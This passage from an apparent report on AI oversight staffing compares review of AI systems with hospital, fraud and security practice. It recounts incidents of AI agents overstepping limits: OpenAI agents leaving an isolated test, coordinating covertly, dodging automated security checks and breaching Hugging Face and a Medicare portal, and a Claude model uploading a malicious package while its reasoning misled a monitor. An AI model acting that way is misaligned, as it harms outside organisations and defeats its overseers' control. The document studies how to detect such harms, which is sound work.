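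Weekends seem to matter less than nights. Sophos reports that out-of-hours launches occurred throughout the week and rose slightly on Thursdays and Fridays. Attackers may not need a whole weekend, since once inside an organisation they took a median of 3 hours and 24 minutes to reach Active Directory, the system that controls user accounts on many company networks. An intruder who entered at 10 p.m. could reach it by 1:30 a.m., more than seven hours before the office opened.

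Semperis, which also sells security products, reported in 2025 that 78% of firms cut their security staffing by half or more at weekends and holidays. If that is typical, intruders can reasonably expect a weaker response then. But the figures from Semperis and Sophos don't measure how many attacks a full weekend team would have stopped. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar firms with and without weekend cover.

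Evidence can also be lost during a long gap in review. Sophos found that some firewalls, which control traffic into a network, kept their logs for only seven days, and a few for just 24 hours. If an intruder gets through a firewall with 24-hour logs on Friday night, the record of the entry is gone by Sunday. Investigators who arrive on Monday may see the damage without being able to tell how the intruder entered or what else they did. Similarly, a reviewer can catch up on an AI agent's weekend actions only if the logs are kept until the reviewer returns.

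### The Grok prompt change

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had changed Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its usual review.

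Users, including a *New York Times* journalist, noticed the fault and shared screenshots. It was easy to spot because Grok replies in public and the claims were obviously out of place. Other users can't see bad advice given in a private chat like the clinic's.

The evidence doesn't show that the hour was to blame. An employee who could bypass review at three in the morning could perhaps have done so during the day too. xAI's statement gives the time of the change but not when its staff learned of the problem or corrected it, so we can't calculate the detection delay. No source measures how much sooner the company would have acted if the change had been made during working hours.

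The hour could still have made things worse. It was the middle of the night in California but around midday in Europe, so many users were awake while the company's local staff were probably asleep. A company with users around the world will leave some of its busiest periods uncovered if it schedules its reviewers around local working hours.

xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a "24/7 monitoring team" to respond when automated systems missed a problem. These address different failures. The extra checks should prevent a repeat of the same change at any hour. The monitoring team would shorten the delay when something else goes wrong at night, provided that its members have the authority to correct or suspend the chatbot themselves.

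VentureBeat reports the promise but doesn't independently confirm that the team exists. The statement omits the team's size and what its members could do without approval. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness, so a team of 12 would have fewer than three people on duty at a time, on average.

There is also little public information about off-hours cover at other AI companies. Waymo's figure of about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time is unusually specific, but it doesn't show whether fewer work at night or on weekends. A more useful disclosure would give the number of reviewers on duty at each hour, the time from a flag to its first review, and the time from that review to a correction. By comparing the two times, outsiders could tell whether delays come from having too few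 reviewers or too few people with the authority to make corrections.

Companies could also use planted cases to measure how the time of day affects review. They could send cases at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. on randomly chosen days and record how long each one takes to reach someone who can change the system. The reviewers should not know the dates, because they might then be especially alert, as the cities were on days when the air monitors were running.

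## How the mix of skills changes what is caught

Two review teams of the same size, working the same hours on the same queue, can catch different harms. Reviewers recognise more harms if they know the subject, read the language and have experience with the system. Recognising a harm prevents further harm only if someone has the authority to act on it.

Suppose a company's four reviewers read all of a week's flagged sessions, of which 100 are harmful: 40 contain abuse, 40 contain wrong medical advice in English, and 20 contain harmful replies in Polish. A generalist recognises 80% of the abuse, 40% of the wrong medical advice and, using translation software, 10% of the harmful Polish replies. A nurse recognises 90% of the wrong medical advice, a Polish speaker recognises 90% of the harmful Polish replies, and each matches a generalist on the other two categories.

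| Team of four | Abuse caught | Medical harms caught | Polish harms caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four generalists | 32 | 16 | 2 | 50 |
| Two generalists, a nurse and a Polish speaker, sessions assigned at random | 32 | 21 | 6 | 59 |
| The same mixed team, sessions matched to skills | 32 | 36 | 18 | 86 |

Hiring specialists helps catch only nine more harms if the software assigns sessions at random, because the nurse then sees just a quarter of the medical sessions. Matching sessions to reviewers' skills helps catch another 27. Matching is easy for sessions in Polish, which software can identify, but harder when a dangerous remark about chest pain comes up in a conversation about booking an appointment.

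The matched team also depends heavily on individuals. If the nurse is on holiday and the generalists read all her sessions, the total still falls from 86 to 66.

These percentages are invented. Hospitals provide the largest real comparisons of staff with different training, although they mostly measure deaths, not detection.

### Nurses with and without degrees

*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) combined the records of 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or over with a survey of 26,516 nurses in the same 300 hospitals. About 1.3% of the patients died in hospital within 30 days of admission. The odds of death were 7% lower for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree (95% confidence interval 3% to 11%), and 7% higher for every extra patient per nurse (3% to 11%).

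So a 10-percentage-point increase in nurses with degrees was associated with about the same reduction in mortality as one fewer patient per nurse. Aiken and colleagues compare a hospital where 60% of nurses have degrees and each cares for six patients with one where 30% have degrees and each cares for eight. Their model predicts almost 30% lower mortality in the first hospital. The difference in education alone would account for a reduction of about 20%, and the difference in workload alone for about 12%.

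Hospitals with more graduates may also be better in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for each hospital's size, teaching status, technology and working environment for nurses, and for the patients' ages, operations and other illnesses. When they adjusted only for differences between countries, education had no association with deaths (odds ratio 1.00).

The result could still be right, because teaching hospitals may employ more graduates and also treat sicker patients, which would hide a real benefit until researchers adjusted for it. But the whole finding depends on the adjustments being correct. The study also compares hospitals at roughly one point in time, so it can't show whether deaths fell when a hospital hired more graduates.

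Other studies have similar findings, but many of them are not fully independent of each other. The review *The Association between the Mental Health Nurse-to-Registered Nurse Ratio and Patient Outcomes* found that 15 of 20 studies of nurse education and patient outcomes came from an overlapping group of researchers who used essentially the same method, so a flaw in that method would affect most of the studies.

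A study by Yakusheva and colleagues measured the share of each patient's care that came from nurses with degrees, for 8,526 patients and 1,477 nurses. According to *The Association between Nursing Skill Mix and Patient Outcomes*, each 10% increase in that share was associated with 11% lower odds of death. *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality*, a Belgian study that followed individual wards over time, also linked better-educated nurses to fewer deaths. These two studies make it less likely that the association comes only from comparing whole hospitals.

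Walter Sermeus, who worked on the nine-country study, thinks detection explains part of these results. In a talk at the *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*, he attributed the education result to nurses lacking the knowledge to notice risks early, and the workload result to slips caused by lack of time. One in four nurses said they didn't have time to watch their patients properly. In an AI review team, lack of knowledge would lower sensitivity, and lack of time would mainly lower coverage. The death figures can't confirm his interpretation, because they also reflect treatment.

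### Replacing nurses with assistants

A hospital can also change who does the work while keeping the same headcount. In *Nursing skill mix in European hospitals*, Aiken, Sloane and colleagues studied 275,519 surgical patients in 188 hospitals in six countries. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of professional nurses among all nursing staff was associated with 11% lower odds of death.

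On average, these hospitals had six nursing staff for every 25 patients, and four of the six were professional nurses. Replacing one of the four with an assistant was associated with a 21% increase in the odds of death, according to the University of Southampton's *Replacing professional nurses with nursing assistants linked to heightened death risk* (2016). The average death rate was 12.8 per 1,000 discharges, so this would mean two to three more deaths per 1,000 discharges.

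The 21% comes from comparing hospitals that already had different mixes, not from an experiment in which hospitals replaced nurses. It also follows almost exactly from the 11%, since replacing one person in six lowers the share of professional nurses by about 17 points. It is therefore a more vivid version of the same finding, with the same risk of confounding.

Evidence from patients followed day by day is less clear. In a 2024 study of English hospitals, Griffiths and colleagues found no evidence that the proportion of registered nurses on a ward was linked to deaths, after accounting for days of low staffing. A higher proportion of senior nurses was associated with slightly fewer deaths, but the association was no longer statistically significant after they also accounted for temporary staff.

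This seems to contradict the European study because the two studies examined different questions. The share of professional nurses ranged from 41% to 87% across the European hospitals. In the English study, registered nurses supplied about 61% of nursing hours on an average day and 60% on an average day of low staffing, so their share changed little when a ward was short-staffed. The English study also measured shortages of registered nurses separately, and each day of such a shortage raised the risk of death by about 8%. A ward that replaced a registered nurse with an assistant could keep the same headcount and still have that shortage.

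A day with too few assistants also raised the risk, by about 7%. Griffiths and colleagues warn against using their results to justify replacing nurses with assistants, and suggest that patients need enough of both. This is a reason for AI oversight teams to keep some generalists rather than replace them all with specialists. A generalist who prepares cases or calls customers can give the clinic's nurse more time to read.

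The English study also measured what happens when hospitals fill gaps with people who may not know the ward. The researchers estimated how much the risk of death would fall if a hospital used different staff to prevent a shortage:

| Staff who fill the gap | Estimated fall in risk of death |
|---|---|
| Permanent registered nurses | 7.7% |
| Temporary registered nurses | 4.1% |
| Assistants from an outside agency | 1.2% |

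Temporary nurses have the same professional qualification as permanent ones, so training probably doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows. One possible reason is that temporary nurses are less familiar with the ward. Another is that hospitals may use more temporary staff when a ward is already in difficulty. Outside reviewers hired for a busy week might similarly detect fewer problems per hour than a company's own staff, at least until they learn what the system usually gets wrong.

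### Experience when the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues also tested whether experience protects people who check an AI system's work. They divided 27 radiologists by experience and had them rate how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 AI ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

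| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

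This makes the value of experience hard to see in ordinary records. If the AI were wrong in one case out of 50 and readers behaved as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced group would rate 78.5% of cases correctly overall and the very experienced group 81.6%. The experienced group would catch far more of the AI's errors, but a manager looking at the overall rates could reasonably conclude that three percentage points don't justify the higher salaries.

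The exact figures won't carry over to a working clinic. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the system was simulated, so the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice, not to a real product. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was, which would tend to cause false alarms rather than missed cancers.

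In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in arteries, in brain scans with and without an AI system. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

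These results suggest that experience can protect people completely against some wrong suggestions, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The wrong suggestions were also findings that the AI invented. For undetected harm, the more important error is a reassuring suggestion about a dangerous case, and someone who resists invented findings won't necessarily resist false reassurance.

Other experiments give less reason to rely on experts. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that in chest radiography, clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. So experience usually reduces the damage from a wrong suggestion, but how much depends on the task and the error. All of these experiments used medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident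 text would mislead people more, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

### Reviewers who read the language

A reviewer who doesn't know the language of a conversation has almost no chance of recognising a subtle harm in it. Translation software helps, but it can turn a slang threat into a harmless phrase or lose the difference between "take" and "don't take". Translating also takes time, so a team with no one who reads a language may review fewer sessions in it and miss more of the harm in each.

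Online platforms face this problem on a large scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, how accurate their automated moderation is in each language, and how many people use the service in each member state. Outsiders can therefore roughly compare the number of moderators available in a language with the number of people who need them.

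Suppose a platform has 500 moderators for a language with 50 million users, and four for a language with 2 million. That is 10 moderators per million users in the first language and 2 in the second. Four people are also too few to keep someone on duty at all hours. Someone who saw only the platform's total of 504 moderators would miss both problems.

The comparison is only a rough guide. A moderator who reads three languages may be counted under all three, so adding up the figures can overstate the size of the team. User counts by country also don't match user counts by language, because Austrians and Germans share moderators, while Belgians need moderators for several languages. Moderators can judge many images without reading anything, so the ratio is most informative for harms that depend on words, which include most of the harms a chatbot can cause.

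AI companies could publish the same figures for their reviewers. They could also test reviewers more directly by translating one harmful conversation into ten languages, planting the versions among real cases, and recording how many the reviewers recognise.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that searched benefit claims for signs of fraud and made many decisions on its own. The agency also cut about a third of its staff, roughly 400 people, according to press accounts. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported, sent questionnaires about discrepancies, and could find someone guilty of fraud if it received no satisfactory answer. The state then demanded repayment with heavy penalties.

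Here the harm was a false accusation, and the missing skill was recognising an innocent explanation. An experienced caseworker may know, for example, that an employer's quarterly wage total doesn't show which weeks a person worked. Software that spreads the total evenly over the quarter can make an honest claimant appear to have hidden earnings.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It concluded that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 that had involved a person. Human judgement may not explain all of this difference, because the two groups may have contained different cases. People who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to reach a caseworker than people who never saw it, and their answers also gave the caseworker more evidence.

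The figures may also understate what caseworkers did. The review covered findings of fraud, so it would not include accusations that caseworkers had dismissed. But 44% is a very high error rate for work that someone had supposedly checked. "Some human involvement" can mean that an overloaded employee approved the software's conclusion without the time or authority to question it. A fair test would have randomly assigned similar cases to software alone or to software with a caseworker.

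### OpenAI's missed warnings

Even specialists can miss a harm if each of them understands only part of it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the repository of AI tools, during OpenAI's internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and look for answers to the test elsewhere.

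OpenAI's staff saw signs of this for weeks. A technical report by OpenAI gives the following dates:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May (Tuesday) | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June (Saturday) | An alert about network scanning, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
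| 5 July (Sunday) | Signs that someone had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 17 July (Friday) | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a security breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July (Sunday) | An alert about unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours |
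| 20 July (Monday) | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the breach to recognise their involvement. Hugging Face noticed the breach sooner but didn't know who was behind it. The two companies connected the events only when they compared the stolen credentials.

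*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June, the alert worked and staff correctly identified the activity behind it, but they misjudged what it meant. Network scanning might not have seemed alarming because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. The on-call engineer at the online shop made a similar mistake.

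On-call staff at OpenAI knew on 27 June that agents were using an improvised message board. After the outage on 5 July, according to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or how significant its messages were. They had the service repaired and let the tests resume. OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can require experts in alignment, safety, security and model training. A network security expert might see an ordinary intrusion, while an expert in AI behaviour might be more worried that separate agents had started to cooperate.

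Metz and Stone report that METR and Redwood Research, which independently assessed the incident, found that the agents tried to avoid automated security checks but seemed to put less effort into avoiding detection by people. This makes it more plausible that someone with the right knowledge could have understood the signs earlier.

Although 27 June was a Saturday, that alone does not show that the weekend was to blame. The alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays and both led to action, while the first observation came on or about a Tuesday and did not stop the agents. OpenAI does not cite staff numbers in its explanations. It stresses missing safeguards and says that the monitoring it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Because this was an internal test with safeguards turned off, it is weak evidence about how often reviewers miss harms in products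 that customers use.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning. If the staff on call can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity. This gives a responder who doesn't understand what the agents are doing a reason to pause them, whereas before she might have let them continue. It will also interrupt some tests that turn out to be harmless. The company also plans to specify who may decide to stop a test.

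OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company can say this with some confidence because it now knows what to look for, but the monitoring may do less well against a different kind of failure. The people who receive an alert must also recognise what it means, or follow a rule to pause when they don't.

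## Estimating the harms that nobody recorded

A company that cuts its review team will usually record fewer incidents because it finds fewer. A manager who sees only the records could conclude that the system has become safer and use the lower count to justify another cut.

This is surveillance bias again, but it runs in the opposite direction from the bias in the 1986 thrift inspections. Medical researchers have measured how much surveillance bias can distort a comparison.

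### Blood clots in hospitals

After surgery, some patients develop blood clots in their veins, which can travel to the lungs and kill. Hospitals in the US publish their clot rates as a measure of quality, but doctors need a scan to confirm a clot. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, used the insurance records of 954,926 surgical patients to divide 2,786 hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned. The last row of this table shows the number of clots per scan.

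| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Recorded clots per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Recorded clots per 100 scans | 16 | 8 |

Part of the difference in recorded clots could be real, since hospitals whose patients get more clots have more reason to scan. But hospitals with the best quality scores recorded more clots than those with the worst (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8), even though they gave preventive treatment to slightly more patients (95.5% against 93.3%). Patients who chose a hospital by its published clot rate would therefore tend to avoid the hospitals with better quality scores.

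Dividing the number of clots found by the number of scans reverses the ranking of hospitals but doesn't solve the problem. The ranking probably reverses because hospitals that scan few patients choose the ones who look most likely to have a clot. Similarly, a small AI review team that reads only the most alarming flags will find many harms per case reviewed but few in total, and neither figure measures how many harms the system caused.

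Other studies show how many clots go unnoticed without routine scans. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reports clots in 5.5% of brain-injury patients where doctors scanned only on suspicion, 15.1% where they scanned everyone once, and 20.7% where they scanned everyone twice a week. Each of the two higher figures comes from a single group of patients, so differences between the patients could explain some of the gap. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study of injured patients in which doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots that weekly scans found.

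The extra clots that routine scanning finds may matter less than the ones doctors would have found anyway. According to the brain-injury review, routine scanning finds more clots in the limbs without reducing the number that reach the lungs. An AI company that doubles its review team may likewise find mostly minor harms, so it should count severe harms separately.

A record of how much monitoring the team did would also help. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* warns that "No report does not equal no occurrence" and recommends that reports state which adverse events surgeons monitored and how often each did and did not occur. An AI company could likewise publish the number of sessions it read beside the number of harms it found. Readers could then spot surveillance bias, but the company would still have to estimate the harms it missed.

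### Reading a random sample

The most direct way to estimate missed harms is to read some of the sessions that nobody flagged. Suppose a filter leaves 1,000,000 sessions unflagged in a month. The company reads 2,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 3 are harmful, or 0.15%. If the rest are similar, about 1,500 of the million unflagged sessions are harmful.

Because the sample contains so few harmful sessions, chance has a large effect on the estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 300 to 4,400. To narrow it, the company has to read far more sessions. If it read 8,000 and found 12 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 1,500, but the interval would be about 800 to 2,600. At six minutes a session, the reading would take 800 hours instead of 200.

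Finding nothing doesn't mean that there is nothing to find. If p is the share of unflagged sessions that are harmful and n is the number the company reads, then

chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.15% of sessions are harmful, an audit of 2,000 sessions has about a 5% chance of finding none. Finding none is therefore just compatible with 1,500 harmful sessions among the million. For an audit that finds no harmful sessions, dividing 3 by the number of sessions read gives roughly the highest rate that the audit can't rule out with 95% confidence.

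The estimate also depends on how accurately the auditors judge sessions. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful ones, the estimated total rises to nearly 1,900. False alarms make the estimate too high. Auditors who wrongly label one harmless session in 1,000 as harmful would add about two false cases to the three real ones. A second person should therefore check every case the auditors label harmful, which takes little time because there are so few.

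A random audit depends on every session having had the same chance of selection, including sessions at night, on weekends and in less common languages. It also depends on the harm being visible in the record. A nurse can recognize a chatbot's dangerous advice about chest pain by reading the conversation, but a reviewer would need a coding agent's logs to find that it deleted a table and left this out of its summary.

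Companies can learn more from the same reading time by sampling some groups of sessions more heavily and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes one way to choose the groups. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. But AI judges also found violations that users apparently hadn't noticed, so auditors still need to read some conversations that ended happily.

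### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and letting them go. They then catch a second batch and see what share of it carries a mark. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of harms if two channels find them independently.

Suppose a company's internal review finds 60 harms in a quarter. Users and other outsiders report 40, and 12 harms are on both lists. Outsiders therefore found 12 of the 60 harms that the reviewers knew about, or 20%. If outsiders find 20% of all harms, their 40 reports imply 200 in total:

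estimated total = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different harms, which leaves 112 of the estimated 200 that nobody has found. This figure is also uncertain. If 8 harms had happened to appear on both lists, the estimated total would be 300, and if 16 had, it would be 150.

The calculation assumes the two channels are independent, meaning that a harm on one list is no more likely than any other harm to be on the second. Real channels often find the same conspicuous cases. Suppose there are 200 harms, but reviewers and users both notice mainly abusive replies, so that 24 harms are on both lists. The estimate is then only 100, and the company would think 24 harms remained hidden when the real number was 124. Harms that neither channel can find, such as wrong advice that both users and reviewers believe, don't enter the estimate.

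OpenAI has reported that its automatic monitor for its own staff's coding agents flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as some they had not reported, according to IT Brief UK. Because every case on the employees' list was also on the monitor's list, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of zero hidden cases. A more plausible explanation for the overlap is that employees report the most obvious misbehaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to detect. The comparison still suggests that the monitor catches obvious cases.

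Errors can also make the estimate too high by reducing the number of harms that appear on both lists. This happens if reviewers skip any case that a user has already reported, or if nobody realises that two records describe one event. In 2026 a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a test by its developer, Anthropic. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic had a transcript of the upload, but its staff didn't find it until they reviewed their tests in July.

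Outsiders could make these estimates if companies said which reported cases they already knew about. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six sets of investigators found OpenAI's agents communicating through more than ten websites that the company had not disclosed. OpenAI may already have known about them. Outside researchers traced more than 15,000 edits on a German programming wiki to OpenAI's agents in late August, but when Reuters reported this on 4 September, company officials had already known for weeks, according to The Next Web. Without knowing which sites both OpenAI and the investigators found, outsiders can't estimate how many others there were.

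### Planting known cases

A company can measure its reviewers' sensitivity by putting cases it knows to be harmful into their queue. Suppose it plants 50 and the reviewers recognise 40, or 80%. If they also recognised 160 real harms in the same period, they probably reviewed about 200 real harms and misjudged 40. With only 50 planted cases, their true sensitivity could be from about 66% to 90%, so they could have misjudged from 18 to about 80.

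This estimate covers only the cases that reviewers opened. To test the filter and the queue as well, the company has to plant test cases before the filter, for example by having testers hold harmful conversations with the chatbot. If reviewers recognise 34 of 100 such conversations in time, the estimated detection rate for the whole process, from flag to recognition, is 34%.

The hardest condition to meet is that planted cases resemble real harms, because staff can write only the kinds of harm they have thought of. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledged a test of its coding monitor was easier in several respects than real use, so the monitor's score on that test probably overstates its sensitivity.

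Real incidents make more realistic tests than artificial ones. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught several past break-ins by its models. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident. The reasoning included a long argument that the model was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. An artificial case written by staff might not have included such an argument. However, known incidents may be easier to detect than those still hidden, because somebody has already found them.

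Reviewers must also be unable to tell planted cases from real ones. If every fake customer's account was created that morning, reviewers will soon learn to recognise the fakes and take extra care with them. Frequent planted cases can also make reviewers more likely to catch problems, so a company that wants to measure ordinary performance should plant only a few at a time, which means it will need months to collect enough results.

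### Searching old records

A company that keeps its logs can search them again once it knows what to look for. Anthropic did this after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July the company stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 past runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

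The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. Capture-recapture could not have worked because the victims' list was empty, so the formula would have divided by zero.

On 2 September, US congressman Casar (2026) pressed Anthropic on whether these three incidents were the only ones. A week later the company disclosed a fourth, from January. Its first search had left out some tests that also had internet access, and staff came across those tests in August while gathering transcripts for METR's independent review.

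Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is better evidence than the first search provided, but finding four known incidents is a weak test. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search.

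OpenAI's review found that an agent the company had asked to research medical spending had broken into an Australian government website. The agent got into non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the break-in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the US). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August.

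| Incident | When it happened | When somebody recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | About 7 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | About 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September, by OpenAI | Under 4 months |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | Up to 55 days |
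| AI agents going beyond the scope of a UK government test | After 25 July | By 3 August, by the testers | At most 9 days |

The last row comes from OpenAI, which heard from the UK's AI Security Institute about events in the institute's own test. The test ran on simulated networks, and the institute was examining it just after starting it. Once Anthropic looked, it found its first three incidents in one day. Most of its delay was therefore time when nobody was searching, and a search every two weeks could have shortened it to a few weeks at most.

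The Medicare case also shows that when one organisation notices a fault, the one that can repair it may not find out. OpenAI could restrain its agent, but only Services Australia, which runs the portal, could fix the flaw in it. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. The email then waited almost 36 hours because it went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

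OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the search covers tests back to November 2025. A search can find only what is in the logs and what the searchers think to look for, so the number of incidents it finds is a minimum. The incidents in the table all come from tests or internal use, often with some safeguards switched off, so they can't show how often such harms occur in products that customers use.

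The searches produced surveillance bias. Companies found more incidents in the summer of 2026 largely because they had started looking for them. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise that summer, even though some of them had happened months earlier.

### Why recent months look cleaner

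Because people find many harms late, the latest months in any incident log are incomplete. Suppose a system causes 100 harms a month that the company will eventually find. It finds 40 in the month they happen, 30 in the next, 20 in the one after that and 10 in the fourth. At the end of July, the log shows:

| Month of harm | Found so far | Still to find |
|---|---|---|
| April | 100 | 0 |
| May | 90 | 10 |
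| June | 70 | 30 |
| July | 40 | 60 |

Harm seems to have fallen by 60% since April, but actual harm hasn't changed. By October, the July figure will have risen to 100, and October will seem to be the month with the least harm instead.

If delays in finding harms are stable, the company can correct for them. Suppose that, of the harms it eventually finds, it usually finds 40% in the month they happen. If it finds 40 of July's harms in July, it can estimate that the total will be 40 / 0.4 = 100. But cutting staff lengthens the delays. If the company lost half its reviewers at the start of July and found only 20 of the month's harms that month, the same correction would give 50, and harm would seem to have halved just as oversight got worse. The correction also leaves out harms that nobody will ever find.

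On 22 July 2026, Anthropic knew of none of its four break-ins. It knew of three on 24 July, and it disclosed the fourth on 9 September, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. The company had stopped the tests on 23 July, so the rise in known break-ins came entirely from searching. Hospitals can undercount harms for a similar reason. *Incidences and variations of hospital acquired venous thromboembolism in Australian hospitals* notes that its rates may miss clots that began in hospital if doctors diagnosed them only after the patient went home.

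If a company recorded when each incident happened and when somebody recognised it, it could see whether incidents were taking longer to recognise. It could then compare months after the same amount of time had passed, such as the April harms known by the end of April with the July harms known by the end of July.

### What a smaller team stops measuring

When a company cuts staff, random audits are likely to be the first of these estimation methods it drops. Audits need the same reviewers who handle flagged cases, and those reviewers find few harms in the time they spend on them. In the audit above, 200 hours of reading produced three harmful sessions. A manager with a growing backlog could detect far more harmful sessions in the short term by moving those hours to flagged cases.

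Shrinking the audit is only slightly better than stopping it. If the company reads 200 unflagged sessions a month instead of 2,000 and finds nothing harmful, it can't rule out that 1.5% of sessions are harmful, or 15,000 in the million. It could pool ten months of small audits to reach 2,000 sessions, but it would learn about a change in the system far too late.

Planted cases last longer because the company can reuse them after the people who wrote them have left. But the results gradually become less trustworthy as reviewers learn to recognise the cases and the system starts to fail in new ways. Measured sensitivity can then hold steady, or even improve, while reviewers miss more of the real harms.

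Capture-recapture still works after a cut to the review team, but it is less precise. If the internal team finds 30 harms instead of 60, about 6 of them should also appear in the 40 outside reports, and the estimated total is still 200. But if the overlap happens to be 3 or 9, the estimate becomes 400 or 133. The number of outside reports doesn't depend on the size of the review team, but someone still has to read them.

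Retrospective searches are the easiest method to continue after a staff cut, because software does much of the work and the company can postpone them, provided it keeps the logs. A company that wants to save money on both reviewers and storage should therefore cut storage last. If it can also reserve a fixed number of hours for audits, however long the queue gets, it should start doing so before the staff cut so that it can compare the full team's results with the smaller team's.

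## What hospitals learned from comparing weekends with weekdays

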